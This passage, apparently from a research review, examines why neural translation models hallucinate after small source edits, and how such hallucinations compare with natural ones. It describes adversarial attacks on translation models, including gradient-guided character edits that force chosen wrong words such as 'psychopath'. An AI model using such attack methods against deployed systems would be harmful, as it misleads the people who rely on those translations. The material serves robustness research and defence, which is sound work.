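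This evidence is less direct than the word "memorisation" implies, because Xu did not train models without these pairs to see whether they could still produce the translations. Text that resembles a hallucination may simply be formulaic. In a stock legal phrase, for example, each word is easy to predict from the ones before it, so the model has little need to attend to different parts of the source. The model could learn such a phrase from hundreds of examples, whereas Feldman's theory concerns examples that are nearly unique.

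Raunak and colleagues may therefore be describing one part of the failure and Xu another. If so, a small edit easily disrupts the translation of a rare sentence that the model has only memorised, and the model instead produces a familiar phrase that depends little on the source. This would fit the example in which deleting one letter from "Maternal breastfeeding" produced a phrase about funds for United Nations peacekeeping. Xu's experiment extends the memorisation hypothesis, but it involved no edits to the source and so doesn't repeat the test by Raunak and colleagues.

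### Tokens the model has barely learned

A small edit can also have a large effect if it introduces a rare token. Training adjusts a source token's vector mainly when that token appears in a sentence. A token that appears in thousands of sentences ends up with a vector the rest of the network can use, but one that appears only five times may keep a nearly arbitrary vector. The encoder mixes this vector into those of the surrounding words, so one poorly learned token can affect how the model represents the whole sentence.

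This explains well why an unknown-word token did far more damage than the common word "e" at the same positions in the Romanian experiment by Tang and colleagues. It may also explain why the fragments of a misspelled word can be harmful.

How far the damage from a bad vector spreads evidently depends on the rest of the network as well as on the token. Tang and colleagues gave the Romanian sentence about the periodical "Cugetul", still containing its unknown token, to the model they had trained further with the entropy penalty. It wrote that the journalist Ludmila Gorbul had founded a regular publication in July 1996, and left out only the publication's name. The comparison model, trained further without the penalty, recovered the date and most of the journalist's name but added that the publication had appeared in the Official Journal of the European Union.

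The main problem with this explanation is that inserting common words can also cause hallucinations. In the memorisation experiment, all 30 inserted words appeared many times in the training data, yet the model still hallucinated hundreds of times. Deletions are another problem, because removing a letter in the character-based models of Shi and colleagues introduced no new token, yet a few outputs were unrelated to the source.

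A broader version of the explanation can account for some of these cases. A model may have been trained on every token in a sentence but never on that combination. "Aternal" consists of familiar letters in an unfamiliar order, and a common word can be just as out of place before a sentence that would never normally begin with it. But this version is hard to distinguish from the long-tail explanation, because in both the model fails on input unlike its training data.

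The 2018 finding that a larger vocabulary reduced hallucinations is ambiguous evidence. A larger vocabulary leaves fewer strange fragments, but each token also appears less often in training. If poorly learned vectors were the main problem, the larger vocabulary might have made it worse.

### How the causes could combine

Rare tokens, memorisation and amplification can all contribute to one hallucination. A poorly learned token or an insertion at the start of the sentence disturbs the encoder's vectors. This does little harm if the model has learned from many similar sentences, but it may stop the model from translating a sentence it has memorised. The decoder then chooses a wrong opening word, and as the output grows, the words already chosen make a familiar continuation more likely. No experiment described here traces a single failure through all these stages.

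The causes should produce different results when only one factor changes. If the quality of the token's vector matters most, a rare word should do more harm than a common one in the same position of the same sentence. If memorisation matters most, the harm should vary more between sentences than between words, as it did for Raunak and colleagues within their set of 30 common words. If amplification matters most, supplying the correct first few words of the translation should prevent many of the failures, even with the edit still in the source. That last test would reverse the experiment in which Voita and colleagues forced a decoder to continue from an unrelated opening.

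Raunak and colleagues suggest two remedies that would also test their hypothesis, but they did not try either. One is to create more training examples resembling the memorised ones, so that the memorised ones no longer belong to the long tail. The other is to use training methods designed to prevent memorisation. If either change reduced hallucinations, that would be better evidence that memorisation causes them than a correlation with memorisation values, particularly if the training examples contained none of the edits used in the test.

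They also argue that their findings from a small model should apply to larger systems, because word frequencies in natural language have a long tail at any scale. A kind of sentence that appears once in 100,000 pairs will appear about ten times in a million, so memorising it is less necessary. But the larger set also contains single examples of kinds too rare to have appeared in the smaller one. With more data, the fragile sentences should therefore be of rarer kinds and make up a smaller share of what people ask a system to translate, but they should not disappear. This is consistent with the deletion experiments by Shi and colleagues, in which ten times more training data lowered the rate of severe errors in every comparison but never eliminated them.

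## How this relates to adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, usually after a deliberate search, to make a model fail. The idea comes from work on images, where a change too faint for people to notice can make a classifier give the wrong label. In a hallucination under perturbation, a small edit also causes a large failure, but most attacks on translation models target other kinds of failure.

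Cheng, Jiang and Macherey (2019), in *Robust Neural Machine Translation with Doubly Adversarial Inputs*, give a general definition. For an input x with correct output y, an adversarial example is the edited input x′ that solves

maximise J(x′, y) subject to R(x′, x) ≤ ε

where J measures how badly the model does, R measures how noticeable the edit is, and ε is the limit on R. For translation they set J to −log p(y | x′), so the worst edit is the one that makes the reference translation least probable. The model's new output may then be unrelated to the source, but it may also contain one wrong word, or be a good translation that differs from the reference.

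### Why text differs from images

For an image, R can be the largest change to any pixel. Text has no such standard distance, and a reader can see even a one-letter edit. Such an edit can also change the meaning. Replacing one letter turns the German "nacht" (night) into "nackt" (naked), so a model that then writes "nude" is correct. Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou (2018) give this example in *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation*. They avoided the problem by rejecting any edit that produced another word in the vocabulary.

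Changes in a translation are also harder to judge than changes in an image label. A changed translation may be just as good because a sentence has many correct translations, whereas an image classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels, and any change from the right label is an error.

*Seq2Sick* (Cheng, Yi et al., 2018) argues that translation models are more robust than image classifiers because the attacker has fewer possible edits and the model has almost unlimited possible outputs. The argument is sound if the attacker wants one particular sentence, and the researchers found some sentences impossible to produce. It is much weaker if any change to the translation counts as success, and they left that kind of attack out of their experiments because it was too easy.

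### Between random noise and worst-case search

Researchers can measure the average effect of random edits, or search each sentence for the most damaging edit. Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026) studied the average case in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, using three open models that classify text. They applied 200 random edits, such as typos and formatting changes, to each prompt. The average internal response to the edited prompts often differed from the response to the original, so random edits can shift a model's internal response in one direction instead of cancelling out.

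The insertion test for hallucinations lies between these two approaches. It uses no information about the model's weaknesses, but it tries many tokens on the same sentence and counts the sentence in the per-sentence rate if any of them causes a hallucination. If researchers draw n edits at random, on average 1/(n + 1) of all possible edits will be worse than the worst one drawn. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 30-token sentence has 31 × 32,000 = 992,000 possible single insertions. After 300 random tries, an average of about 3,300 insertions would still be worse than any of those tried. The per-sentence rate is therefore a lower limit on what a full search would find.

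*Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation* (2017) measured the average effects of editing French, German and Czech talks before translating them into English. For natural noise, Belinkov and Bisk collected real mistakes from Wikipedia revisions and language learners' writing, then replaced every word for which they had found a mistake. This changed about 40 per cent of the German words in the test set. Their synthetic edits changed most or all of the words. The table gives BLEU on the 100-point scale for German.

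| Model | Clean text | Natural mistakes | Two letters swapped per word | One wrong key per word | All letters scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters grouped into words | 34.8 | 14.0 | 9.3 | 6.4 | 1.0 |
| Characters only | 30.0 | 12.7 | 5.7 | 3.0 | 0.3 |
| Byte pair encoding | 34.2 | 10.7 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

This is far more damage than one typing mistake, and the scores don't measure hallucinations. But Belinkov and Bisk also show how the three models translated a scrambled German passage that a native speaker translated without trouble. The characters-only model repeated a phrase about the most important features of Cambridge. The byte pair model copied most of the German. The third model began correctly, then produced largely unrelated text about crude oil and recycling. The type of failure therefore depended on the model as well as on the edit.

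Ebrahimi and colleagues approximated the worst case. Translating every possible edit of every sentence would take too long, so they estimated the damage from the model's gradient, which gives the effect of a very small change in each input on the loss J. The estimated effect of replacing character a with character b at one position is

∂J/∂x_b − ∂J/∂x_a

where x_a and x_b are the inputs that stand for the two characters at that position. One pass forwards and one pass backwards through the network are enough to rank all the replacements. The rank correlation between this estimate and the real increase in loss was 0.61, so the estimate is a useful guide but can miss the worst edit.

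Using the gradient to choose edits helped little when every word was edited and the only aim was to lower BLEU. Replacing letters in German text lowered BLEU to 4.5 with the gradient and 6.9 at random, while swapping letters lowered it to 4.9 with the gradient and 4.7 at random. The gradient search was much more useful for a specific aim. Successful attempts to remove one chosen word from a translation changed an average of 1.9 characters with the gradient and 6.5 at random. In another experiment, the search altered the German word for "psychotherapist" so that the model wrote "psychopath".

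For these attacks, Ebrahimi and colleagues counted a success only if the rest of the translation stayed close to the original. An edit that turned the whole translation into unrelated text would usually have counted as a failure. Such experiments therefore provide little evidence about how easily a search could find edits that cause hallucinations.

Cheng, Yi and colleagues came closer by trying to change the whole output. Their method shifts the vectors of the source words in the direction that helps the attack, moves them to the nearest real words after each step, and uses a penalty to keep most words unchanged. They tested a recurrent English-to-German model on 500 image captions averaging 11.5 words.

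| Aim of the attack | Success | Source words changed |
|---|---|---|
| No output word the same as before at its position | 89.4% | 3.5 |
| One chosen word in the output | 100% | 1.8 |
| Two chosen words in the output | 91.0% | 4.0 |
| Three chosen words in the output | 69.6% | 5.3 |

The attack compares the two outputs position by position, so the 89.4 per cent is not a hallucination rate. In one example, a caption about a child in the water was first translated as "Ein Kind im Wasser". After the attack, the output began "Kinder sind in der Wasser". It still mentions children and water, but every word has moved or changed.

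The edits were also large, changing 3.5 of 11.5 words, or almost a third of the caption. To force the German for "dog sits" into a translation, the method changed "wearing swim trunks jump" to "wearing dog Leon comes". Because the edited source mentions a dog, a translation that also mentions one is partly right. Cheng, Yi and colleagues checked meaning with a sentiment classifier, on examples from a separate summarisation experiment, and found that only 2.2 per cent changed sentiment. This is weak evidence that the edits preserved meaning, since a sentence can acquire a new subject without becoming more positive or negative.

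### Did the edit preserve the meaning?

Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, turned this objection into a measure. An edit exposes a fault, they argue, only if it damages the translation more than it damages the meaning of the source. Let s_src be the similarity between the original and edited sources, and s_tgt the similarity between a translation and the reference, both from 0 to 1. The relative loss in the translation is

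d_tgt = (s_tgt before the edit − s_tgt after it) / s_tgt before the edit

or zero if the translation didn't get worse. The success of the attack is

S = s_src + d_tgt

and the attack succeeds if S is above 1. This is the same as requiring d_tgt to be larger than 1 − s_src, the similarity that the source has lost.

To choose a similarity score, Michel and colleagues compared three automatic scores with human ratings. The human ratings correlated best with chrF, a score based on short character sequences, at 0.59 for the French sources and 0.50 for the English translations. The correlations for BLEU were 0.42 and 0.36.

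The formula gives mixed results for an inserted word. Suppose a source sentence has 120 letters and its original translation has a chrF score of 0.60. Adding "however" at the start leaves every original character sequence intact, and s_src is 0.99. The last column replaces s_src with an imagined human rating on the 0-to-5 scale that Michel and colleagues used, divided by 5. It assumes a rating of 4 for "however" (same meaning, unnatural wording) and 2 for an inserted "not" (some key information differs).

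| Edit and outcome | s_src | chrF after the edit | d_tgt | S | S with human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "however" at the start, unrelated output | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 1.74 | 1.55 |
| "however" at the start, one word translated worse | 0.99 | 0.57 | 0.05 | 1.04 | 0.85 |
| "not" in the middle, translated correctly | 0.97 | 0.57 | 0.05 | 1.02 | 0.45 |

With automatic similarity, all three count as successful attacks, even though the model in the last row did what it should. With human ratings, the last row no longer counts. The hallucination counts as a successful attack under both measures, and would for any s_src above 0.25. Doubts about whether an inserted word slightly changed the meaning therefore matter a great deal for ordinary attacks but very little for hallucinations.

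The measure also changed the ranking of the attacks. Michel and colleagues replaced three words in each French sentence and translated the result with a Transformer that used byte pair encoding. Unrestricted replacements lowered chrF by 25 per cent but left the source similarity at 0.73, so S was 0.98. Swapping letters inside the words lowered chrF by only 18 per cent, but the source similarity was 0.88, so S was 1.06. Letter swaps were the only method with an average S above 1 for every model and language.

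Later attacks required the edits to preserve the source sentence's meaning. In *A Reinforced Generation of Adversarial Examples for Neural Machine Translation*, Zou, Huang and colleagues (2019) used reinforcement learning to train a program to find such edits, and it succeeded against both recurrent models and Transformers.

Supposedly harmless edits still need to be checked to see whether they preserve meaning. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) presents a collection of 68 edits for testing language models. Tran had a language model judge 313 pairs of original and edited texts. Edits meant to be harmless kept the meaning in 67 per cent of cases on average, compared with 15 per cent for edits meant to change the content. The 67 per cent is probably too low, because the judge also rejected some edits with disguised characters that a person would read correctly.

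### Gradual damage and sudden collapse

Niu, Mathur and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Robustness to Input Perturbations for Neural Machine Translation*, proposed two measures for a whole test set. They define robustness as the share of translation quality that survives the edits:

robustness = BLEU on edited text / BLEU on original text

In their example, noise in the source text lowers one model's score from 40 to 38, while another model's score stays at 37. The first model is still the better choice for noisy text, but its robustness, the noisy score divided by the clean score, is 0.95, and the other's is 1.

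Consistency compares the two outputs with each other, so it needs no reference translation. It is the harmonic mean of the two BLEU scores obtained by treating each output in turn as the reference. A model can be robust without being consistent if it replaces one good translation with another. In practice, robustness and consistency had correlations of 0.91 to 0.98 within each language pair.

The original hallucination test is close to a consistency measure for single sentences, except that it counts only near-total changes. Niu and colleagues' robustness and consistency measures, like average BLEU, can miss a rare hallucination. If one translation in 1,000 becomes unrelated text and the other 999 stay the same, both remain near 99.9 per cent. Both can fall much further if many translations get slightly worse. In one of Niu and colleagues' examples, a single wrong letter changed the translation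 of a Finnish sentence from "It certainly seems very likely" to "It will probably darken quite probably", which is a bad translation but still about probability.

In their deletion study, Shi and colleagues found that average BLEU fell almost linearly as they removed more characters from Chinese sentences, and that the few translations that collapsed after one deletion were clear outliers. Their thresholds explain part of the gap between these outliers and the other translations, but the outliers were also unrelated to the originals rather than just worse versions of them.

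Average accuracy can also hide changes in language models' answers. Tran reports that replacing words with others that people often confuse changed about fifty answers on a science test but hardly affected accuracy, because the edits corrected some answers and made others wrong.

A hallucination is also hard to notice. Someone who knows only the target language may suspect a garbled sentence or a copy of the source, but has little reason to suspect a fluent sentence on the wrong subject. Ordinary errors can be just as hard to spot. In 2017, a Palestinian was wrongly arrested after Facebook's system translated an Arabic "good morning" as "attack them". According to Ebrahimi and colleagues, the system had translated one word as if it were another that differs by one character. The result was fluent, but the error was a mistranslated word, whereas a detached hallucination loses nearly all of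 the source's content and still reads well.

### What training on edited text achieved

Adversarial training adds damaging edits to the training data. Cheng, Jiang and Macherey did this for a Chinese-to-English Transformer in four steps:

1. They picked a quarter of the words in each source sentence at random.
2. For each word, a language model listed ten others that would fit the same place, and the gradient selected the one expected to do the most damage.
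3. They changed half of the words in the target prefix in a similar way, concentrating on those linked to the edited source words.
4. They trained the model to produce the original translation from the edited source and prefix, alongside normal training.

BLEU on unedited test sets rose by an average of 2.25 points. With 15 per cent of the source words replaced by similar ones, the ordinary model scored 35.7 and the new one 39.9. Robustness, as Niu and colleagues define it, rose from 0.80 to 0.85. Consistency, measured as BLEU between the outputs for clean and edited text, rose from 52.5 to 60.7.

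Editing the prefix during training helped more than editing the source. On unedited text, the model scored 44.6 with normal training, 45.2 with edited sources, 46.3 with edited prefixes and 47.0 with both. This fits the idea that decoders do worse because they are never trained on imperfect prefixes. But the comparison used unedited text, so it doesn't show which kind of training edit protected the model against edited input.

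These edits replaced words with plausible alternatives, as the training edits did, so the results provide little evidence about unfamiliar kinds of edit. Michel and colleagues tested a change of edit with a recurrent French-to-English model. Training it on sentences with swapped letters reduced the loss of translation quality caused by new letter swaps from 23.6 to 15.7 per cent. Training on unrestricted word replacements gave no protection against letter swaps, which then caused a loss of 25.7 per cent, and it made translations of clean text worse.

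Several studies tested whether training on artificial misspellings helps with real ones. The table compares their German-to-English results. The last column gives the improvement as a share of the BLEU that the ordinary model lost when it was tested on text with natural mistakes instead of clean text.

| Study | Edits in training | BLEU on natural mistakes, before and after | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
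| Belinkov and Bisk | One wrong key per word | 14.0, 13.9 | None |
| Belinkov and Bisk | All letters scrambled | 14.0, 14.5 | 2% |
| Ebrahimi and colleagues | Random replacements, insertions, deletions and swaps | 17.2, 20.2 | 20% |
| Ebrahimi and colleagues | The same four, chosen by gradient | 17.2, 21.7 | 31% |
| Karpukhin and colleagues | A mixture of random character edits | 12.5, 23.3 | 50% |

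The most likely reason for the spread is that some training edits resembled real mistakes more closely than others. Belinkov and Bisk examined about 40 natural German errors and found that 32 per cent were missing letters and 34 per cent came from the way words sound. Scrambling letters or simulating wrong keystrokes doesn't reproduce these errors. The other two studies included deletions, and Ebrahimi and colleagues calculated that their four kinds of edit could produce 80 per cent of the German mistakes. The studies also used different models and amounts of noise, so the percentages give only a rough ranking.

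Training on natural mistakes worked best, raising the score of the model used by Belinkov and Bisk from 14.0 to 34.6. But the mistakes in the training and test texts came from the same list, which covered only 1,344 German words. The model could learn many of those misspellings individually, which would not help it with new ones.

Subword regularisation needs no misspellings in the training data. Its best-known form, BPE-dropout, randomly skips some merges while splitting the training text, so a common word is sometimes one token and sometimes several, and the model gets more practice with fragments. Niu and colleagues tested it on an English-to-German Transformer trained on 29 million sentence pairs. When a tenth of the words were misspelled, it raised robustness from 74.0 to 83.6 per cent and consistency from 60.6 to 70.7, while BLEU on clean text hardly changed. The model had never been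 trained on these misspellings, so the gain carried over to unseen edits.

The gain did not extend reliably to carelessly written text. BPE-dropout raised BLEU from 31.0 to 31.3 on French reviews but lowered it from 34.2 to 33.4 on English posts translated into French. Niu and colleagues suggest that the large training sets already contained the common misspellings. Karpukhin and colleagues also found no significant benefit from synthetic noise on such posts, although the same training had helped with misspellings inserted into edited text. Careless writing also contains slang, grammatical errors and emojis, which neither method imitates.

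*Machine Translation Robustness to Natural Asemantic Variation* (2022) tested source sentences that differ in wording but can share one English translation. Further training on such variants made models more robust to them, and some gains carried over to languages that had no variants in the training data.

None of these studies counted hallucinations, so a higher average score after misspellings could come entirely from fewer small mistakes. The 2018 training on perturbed copies is more direct evidence, but it too helped mainly with the kinds of edits used in training. BPE-dropout would be worth testing in the same way, because it trains the model on rare fragments without using the test edits.

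### When the translation should have changed

A model can also fail by ignoring an edit. "The man bit the dog" is unusual but clear, and a model that translates it as "the dog bit the man" has lost the meaning by producing the more likely sentence. Parthasarathi, Sinha and colleagues (2021), in *Sometimes We Want Translationese*, looked for this behaviour in Transformers that translate from English into seven languages. They reordered the words of each source sentence in 16 ways, without adding or removing any, and compared two scores:

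β₁ = similarity between the new translation and the original reference

β₂ = similarity between the new translation and a reference reordered by the same rule

On average, β₁ (robustness) was higher than β₂ (faithfulness) for every language and every kind of reordering. The models tended to restore the usual sentence instead of translating the one they received.

Some of this result comes from the measure. If a program shuffles an English sentence and its German reference independently at random, their word orders will not correspond, so even a word-for-word translation will get a low β₂. A reversed sentence has no obvious correct translation either. Swapping two nouns is a better test because the new sentence usually has a definite meaning. β₁ was also higher for these swaps, but mechanically swapping the nouns in the reference can leave articles and endings wrong, which would penalise a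 faithful translation that got them right.

Parthasarathi and colleagues describe the models as hallucinating an unedited sentence. This is not a hallucination by the definitions used for translation, because the output is still closely related to the source. But a model that favours familiar text over its source could show both failures, producing the expected sentence when the source is odd and an unrelated one when an edit disrupts it more severely. No experiment described here measures both failures in the same model.

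The usual tests give a model good scores for ignoring edits, even edits that change the meaning. If the output stays the same after someone inserts "not", the consistency score is perfect and the hallucination test records no failure. Adversarial training could even teach this behaviour. Cheng, Jiang and Macherey's training method pairs each edited source with the original translation, and the language model used to find replacement words may well substitute "she" for "he". They made the same substitution in a Chinese sentence to illustrate the fragility of translation models. The model's new translation was wrong, but the original translation would also have been wrong for the edited sentence, since it began with "he". Such errors would barely affect BLEU scores, and they did not test for them.

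A fairer test would make two edits to the same sentence, one that should barely change the translation and one that should change it in a known way. For many sentences, these edits could be inserting "however" and inserting "not". A model that ignores its source could pass the "however" test but would fail the "not" test, while a fragile model could fail both.

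## Do induced hallucinations resemble natural ones?

According to Guerreiro, Voita and Martins, earlier studies that used noisy data, little training data or weaker models found natural hallucinations in only 0.2 to 2 per cent of translations. Editing sentences takes much less effort as a way to collect examples, and each example comes with a good translation of nearly the same sentence for comparison. But the results apply to everyday translation only if induced hallucinations resemble natural ones. There is good evidence that the two kinds look alike, promising but narrower evidence that the model behaves similarly when it produces them, and weak evidence that they have the same cause.

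### The objection to artificial settings

Guerreiro, Voita and Martins argue that research on hallucinations should start from ordinary text. Artificial settings amplify the problem, so they may not show how a model normally behaves. Most conclusions from those settings also depended on automatic detection rules, and it was unclear whether the rules would work on unedited text.

Researchers trained a German-to-English Transformer and had it translate about 1.3 million clean sentences that it had not seen in training. An existing rule, which counts a translation as a hallucination if its chrF score against the reference is below 1 per cent, flagged two of the translations. Yet professional translators found 294 hallucinations among the 3,415 outputs they annotated.

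Other rules did little better. Almost all the translations flagged for heavy attention to the end-of-sentence token were correct. A rule for identical outputs from different source sentences flagged 47 of the annotated translations, of which 10 were hallucinations and 18 were correct. A rule for repeated phrases raised no false alarms but found only 32 of the 86 oscillatory hallucinations. The best detector that needed no reference was the model's confidence, measured as the average log-probability of the tokens it produced.

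This is strong evidence against the old detection rules, but weaker evidence that the two kinds of hallucination differ. Unrelated English sentences share many short character sequences, so even a fully detached translation will rarely have a chrF score below 1 per cent. A rule with that threshold would probably miss most hallucinations under perturbation too. The result for the end-of-sentence token points to a similarity, because Xu and colleagues found that heavy use of this token was not a sign of hallucination under perturbation either.

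In *HalOmi*, Dale, Voita and colleagues (2023) compared natural and artificial hallucinations. They used NLLB-200, a multilingual Transformer, to translate in 18 directions. To produce the artificial hallucinations, they multiplied the output of every cross-attention layer by 0.3, which weakens the source's influence on the decoder. Professional translators annotated both sets.

For natural hallucinations, the translation model's confidence put 79 per cent of pairs of translations in the right order of severity, compared with 74 per cent for ALTI+, which measures how much the source contributes to the translation. For artificial hallucinations, ALTI+ did better, with 83 per cent compared with 72 per cent for confidence. This reversal remained after Dale and colleagues matched the two sets for type of error, source of text and translation direction. They warn that conclusions from artificial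 data are unlikely to carry over to natural errors.

But they altered the model, not the source sentence. Weakening cross-attention reduces what ALTI+ measures, so ALTI+ had an obvious advantage. They also chose the multiplier so that the model's average confidence matched its confidence in reference translations, which may have made confidence a less useful signal. The experiment is a good reason to distrust hallucinations made by altering a model, but it doesn't test those caused by editing the source sentence.

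### Similarity in appearance

In their study of multilingual models, Guerreiro and colleagues tested the resemblance by running their detectors for natural hallucinations on the hallucinations they had found under perturbation. One detector used ALTI+ to find detached translations, with a threshold so low that only 0.02 per cent of translations of standard test sets in well-resourced languages fell below it. The other flagged a translation as an oscillatory hallucination if its most repeated four-word sequence appeared at least two more times than the most repeated one in the source.

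Together, the detectors caught more than 85 per cent of the hallucinations under perturbation. The rest were usually serious mistranslations that were not necessarily detached from the source, such as copies of the source or output in the wrong language. The human check described earlier gave a similar figure of 87 per cent.

This is a good answer to the worry that edits mostly produce some other kind of error, but it is based on few cases, since the 223 outputs the annotators checked were more than half of all those detected. Guerreiro and colleagues also don't report how many outputs each detector caught, so the overlap could be mostly repetitive text.

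Most hallucinations under perturbation look like natural ones, but they may not represent the full range. In the German-to-English data, 90 of the 294 natural hallucinations were strongly rather than fully detached, meaning they kept some of the source's content. A test that requires almost no shared words will tend to miss such cases.

### A detector trained only on edited sentences

Xu and colleagues tested whether their findings about the model's internal behaviour on edited sentences also held for unedited ones. They trained a small neural network on perturbed data alone to recognise hallucinations, then tested it on natural outputs.

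The classifier had fewer than 400 parameters and took nine numbers as input. Some were the contributions of the first and last few source tokens, chosen because these contributions differed between hallucinations and good translations. The others measured staticity, the tendency of the same source tokens to dominate from step to step. The training set contained about 1,000 examples, split roughly equally between hallucinations under perturbation and good translations. Xu and colleagues trained separate classifiers for English-to-Chinese and German-to-English.

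For the test, they translated TED talk transcripts into Chinese, and European Union legislation into English. Bilingual annotators judged 111 of 408 Chinese outputs and 189 of 423 English outputs to be detached hallucinations. Many of the others were incomplete or partly wrong, including 143 of the remaining 297 Chinese outputs. The classifier therefore had to tell hallucinations apart from other bad translations as well as from good ones.

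The table gives the AUC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen hallucination as more suspicious than a randomly chosen other output. An AUC of 50 is no better than guessing.

| Detector | English to Chinese | German to English |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier with all nine inputs | 96.5 | 91.4 |
| Without staticity | 80.0 | 76.6 |
| Without the contributions of the first and last tokens | 96.1 | 92.7 |
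| Same kinds of input, calculated from attention weights | 68.6 | 70.1 |
| Large language model trained on constructed examples | 93.3 | 45.6 |
| Translation model's own confidence | 49.8 | 37.7 |

The classifier worked very well on hallucinations of a kind it wasn't trained on. Most of its success came from staticity, and removing it lowered the AUC by 15 to 17 points. Removing the contributions of the first and last tokens hardly changed the AUC, although it made the German-to-English classifier less accurate at its chosen threshold. The static pattern therefore seems to carry over from edited to unedited sentences, but a special reliance on the opening words may not.

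XLM-R, the large language model in the table, learned from a different kind of artificial data, which Xu and colleagues made by pairing source sentences with unrelated translations, repeating phrases or dropping clauses. Despite having about 300,000 training examples, it did worse than chance on the German legislation. Hallucinations that a model produces itself, even after an edit to the source sentence, may therefore be a better guide to natural ones than examples constructed this way. The comparison doesn't prove this, because XLM-R read the text while the small classifier used measurements from inside the translation model.

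The test set probably made the transfer look easier than it would be in everyday use. Its talks and legislation were unlike most of the models' training text, and Xu and colleagues chose most of the outputs for their low scores, including about 200 for low BLEU. They had also used very low BLEU to identify the hallucinations in the training data, so the two sets may resemble each other partly because of how they were selected.

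Some of the "natural" source sentences may also have been hard for the model for the same reason as the edited ones. Both German examples that Xu and colleagues print are unedited but entirely in capital letters, and the edits in the training data included wrongly capitalised words.

The classifier also missed some natural hallucinations. According to Xu and colleagues, these included mistranslations of long stretches of text containing rare or unseen tokens. In one, a clause about goods sent to an exhibition became "YOU WILL BE EXCLUSIVE". The static pattern is therefore common in natural hallucinations but not universal.

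### Conflicting results on source contribution

Total source contribution may behave differently in induced and natural hallucinations. Xu and colleagues found it slightly higher than normal in hallucinations under perturbation. In *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*, Dale, Voita and colleagues (2023) used ALTI+ to measure it in the natural German-to-English outputs that Guerreiro, Voita and Martins had collected. Low source contribution identified fully detached hallucinations with an AUC of 98.7, compared with 84.9 for all hallucinations together.

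This could be a real difference between natural hallucinations and those caused by edits, but the two studies used different attribution methods and language pairs. ALTI+ was one of the two detectors that caught most of the hallucinations under perturbation in the multilingual study, so some of those probably had a very low source contribution too. Applying both attribution methods to both types of hallucination from the same model would show whether the difference is real.

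Natural hallucinations don't all have the same internal signs either. The model's confidence was among the best detectors in the data collected by Guerreiro, Voita and Martins, but it was no better than chance on the talks and worse than chance on the legislation. Xu and colleagues observed that a model can have high confidence in a hallucination made of common words and low confidence in a correct translation containing rare ones. So if hallucinations from edited and unedited sentences differ on one measure, that is only weak evidence that they are different kinds of hallucination.

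### Ordinary news

Xu and colleagues also ran a test closer to everyday use. They translated 10,000 randomly chosen English news sentences into Chinese and examined the 20 outputs that each detector rated most suspicious. Only 9 of the classifier's 20 were hallucinations. XLM-R also found 9, and LASER, which compares the meanings of the source and the translation, found 7. Random selection found none.

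When hallucinations are rare, we should expect a low success rate even if they closely resemble those in the training data. On the English-to-Chinese test set, the classifier caught about 86 per cent of hallucinations and wrongly flagged about 4.6 per cent of the other outputs. If 10 of the 10,000 news translations were hallucinations, the same rates would give about 9 correct alarms and 460 false ones, so fewer than 2 per cent of alarms would be right. The false alarm rate on news should be lower than 4.6 per cent, because the test set contained unusually many bad translations.

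Combining detectors made the flags more reliable. Xu and colleagues set each detector to flag 1 per cent of the sentences and counted only sentences flagged by two detectors. The classifier and LASER both flagged 9 sentences, 8 of them correctly (89 per cent precision). The classifier and XLM-R both flagged 12, 10 of them correctly (83 per cent).

The classifier found some natural hallucinations in ordinary news. But the numbers are too small to estimate its accuracy reliably, and nobody checked all 10,000 translations to see how many it missed. It also did no better than XLM-R on its top 20, so its large advantage on German legislation may not extend to everyday text.

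### Do they have the same cause?

Raunak and colleagues proposed that hallucinations under perturbation come from memorised training sentences, and natural ones from noise in the training data, such as source sentences paired with the wrong translations. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) also links natural hallucinations to noisy data.

The evidence for noise as a cause also comes from an artificial setting, because Raunak and colleagues added the noise to the training data themselves. Their experiment shows that noise can cause hallucinations on unedited sentences, but not how many such hallucinations it causes in everyday use. Noise and memorisation may also overlap. A model can't work out a wrong translation from the source sentence, so a model that learns a single mismatched pair has probably memorised it.

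Raunak and colleagues had also suggested that fully detached natural hallucinations are copies of translations in the training data. Guerreiro, Voita and Martins examined 44 distinct examples and found only 4 exact copies. The others contained long passages that appeared often in the training data, so memorised text probably plays some part in natural hallucinations, though a memorised source sentence is not always involved.

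Some natural hallucinations start from the kinds of source errors that researchers introduce on purpose. In *HalOmi*, many of the serious errors came from sources with typos, fragments, dates or several sentences run together. In one case, the model translated part of a timestamp as a Spanish sentence about a social security bill. A misspelling should affect the model in the same way whether a researcher or the original writer made it.

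That can't explain natural hallucinations on clean sentences. Guerreiro, Voita and Martins cite a German sentence inviting guests to move into their rooms, open the windows and enjoy the view. The model translated it as "The staff were very friendly and helpful."

Small changes to the model can repair many natural hallucinations. Guerreiro, Voita and Martins took 200 suspicious translations and had the model translate each source ten more times, with a different random set of its units switched off each time. An automatic quality score then picked the best version. The share of correct translations rose from 33 to 85 per cent, and the number of hallucinations fell by about two thirds. Similarly, undoing the small edit in the perturbation test restores the good translation. Both kinds of hallucination may therefore occur when the model is close to producing a good translation but something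 makes it produce a bad one. Fully detached hallucinations were the hardest to repair, so this explanation fits them less well.

To test directly whether natural hallucinations and those induced by perturbation have different causes, researchers could train one model on clean data and another on the same data with mismatched sentence pairs added, then count both kinds of hallucination in each model. If the added noise increased only the natural ones, that would support the idea that the causes differ.

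## How newer and larger models behave

The hallucination rates given so far come from models built for a single pair of languages. In 2023, Guerreiro and colleagues ran the perturbation test on models that translate between a hundred languages, and on ChatGPT and GPT-4. All of them failed rarely, and almost never when translating into languages with plenty of training text. Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the test on the language models of 2025 and 2026. Researchers have instead measured how much typing mistakes in the source reduce translation quality, and by that measure models have improved a great deal.

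### Multilingual models in 2023

Guerreiro and colleagues translated English Wikipedia sentences into 31 languages. They tested M2M-100 in three sizes, with 418 million, 1.2 billion and 12 billion parameters, and SMaLL100, which has 330 million. SMaLL100 was trained to imitate the largest M2M-100 model, a method called distillation.

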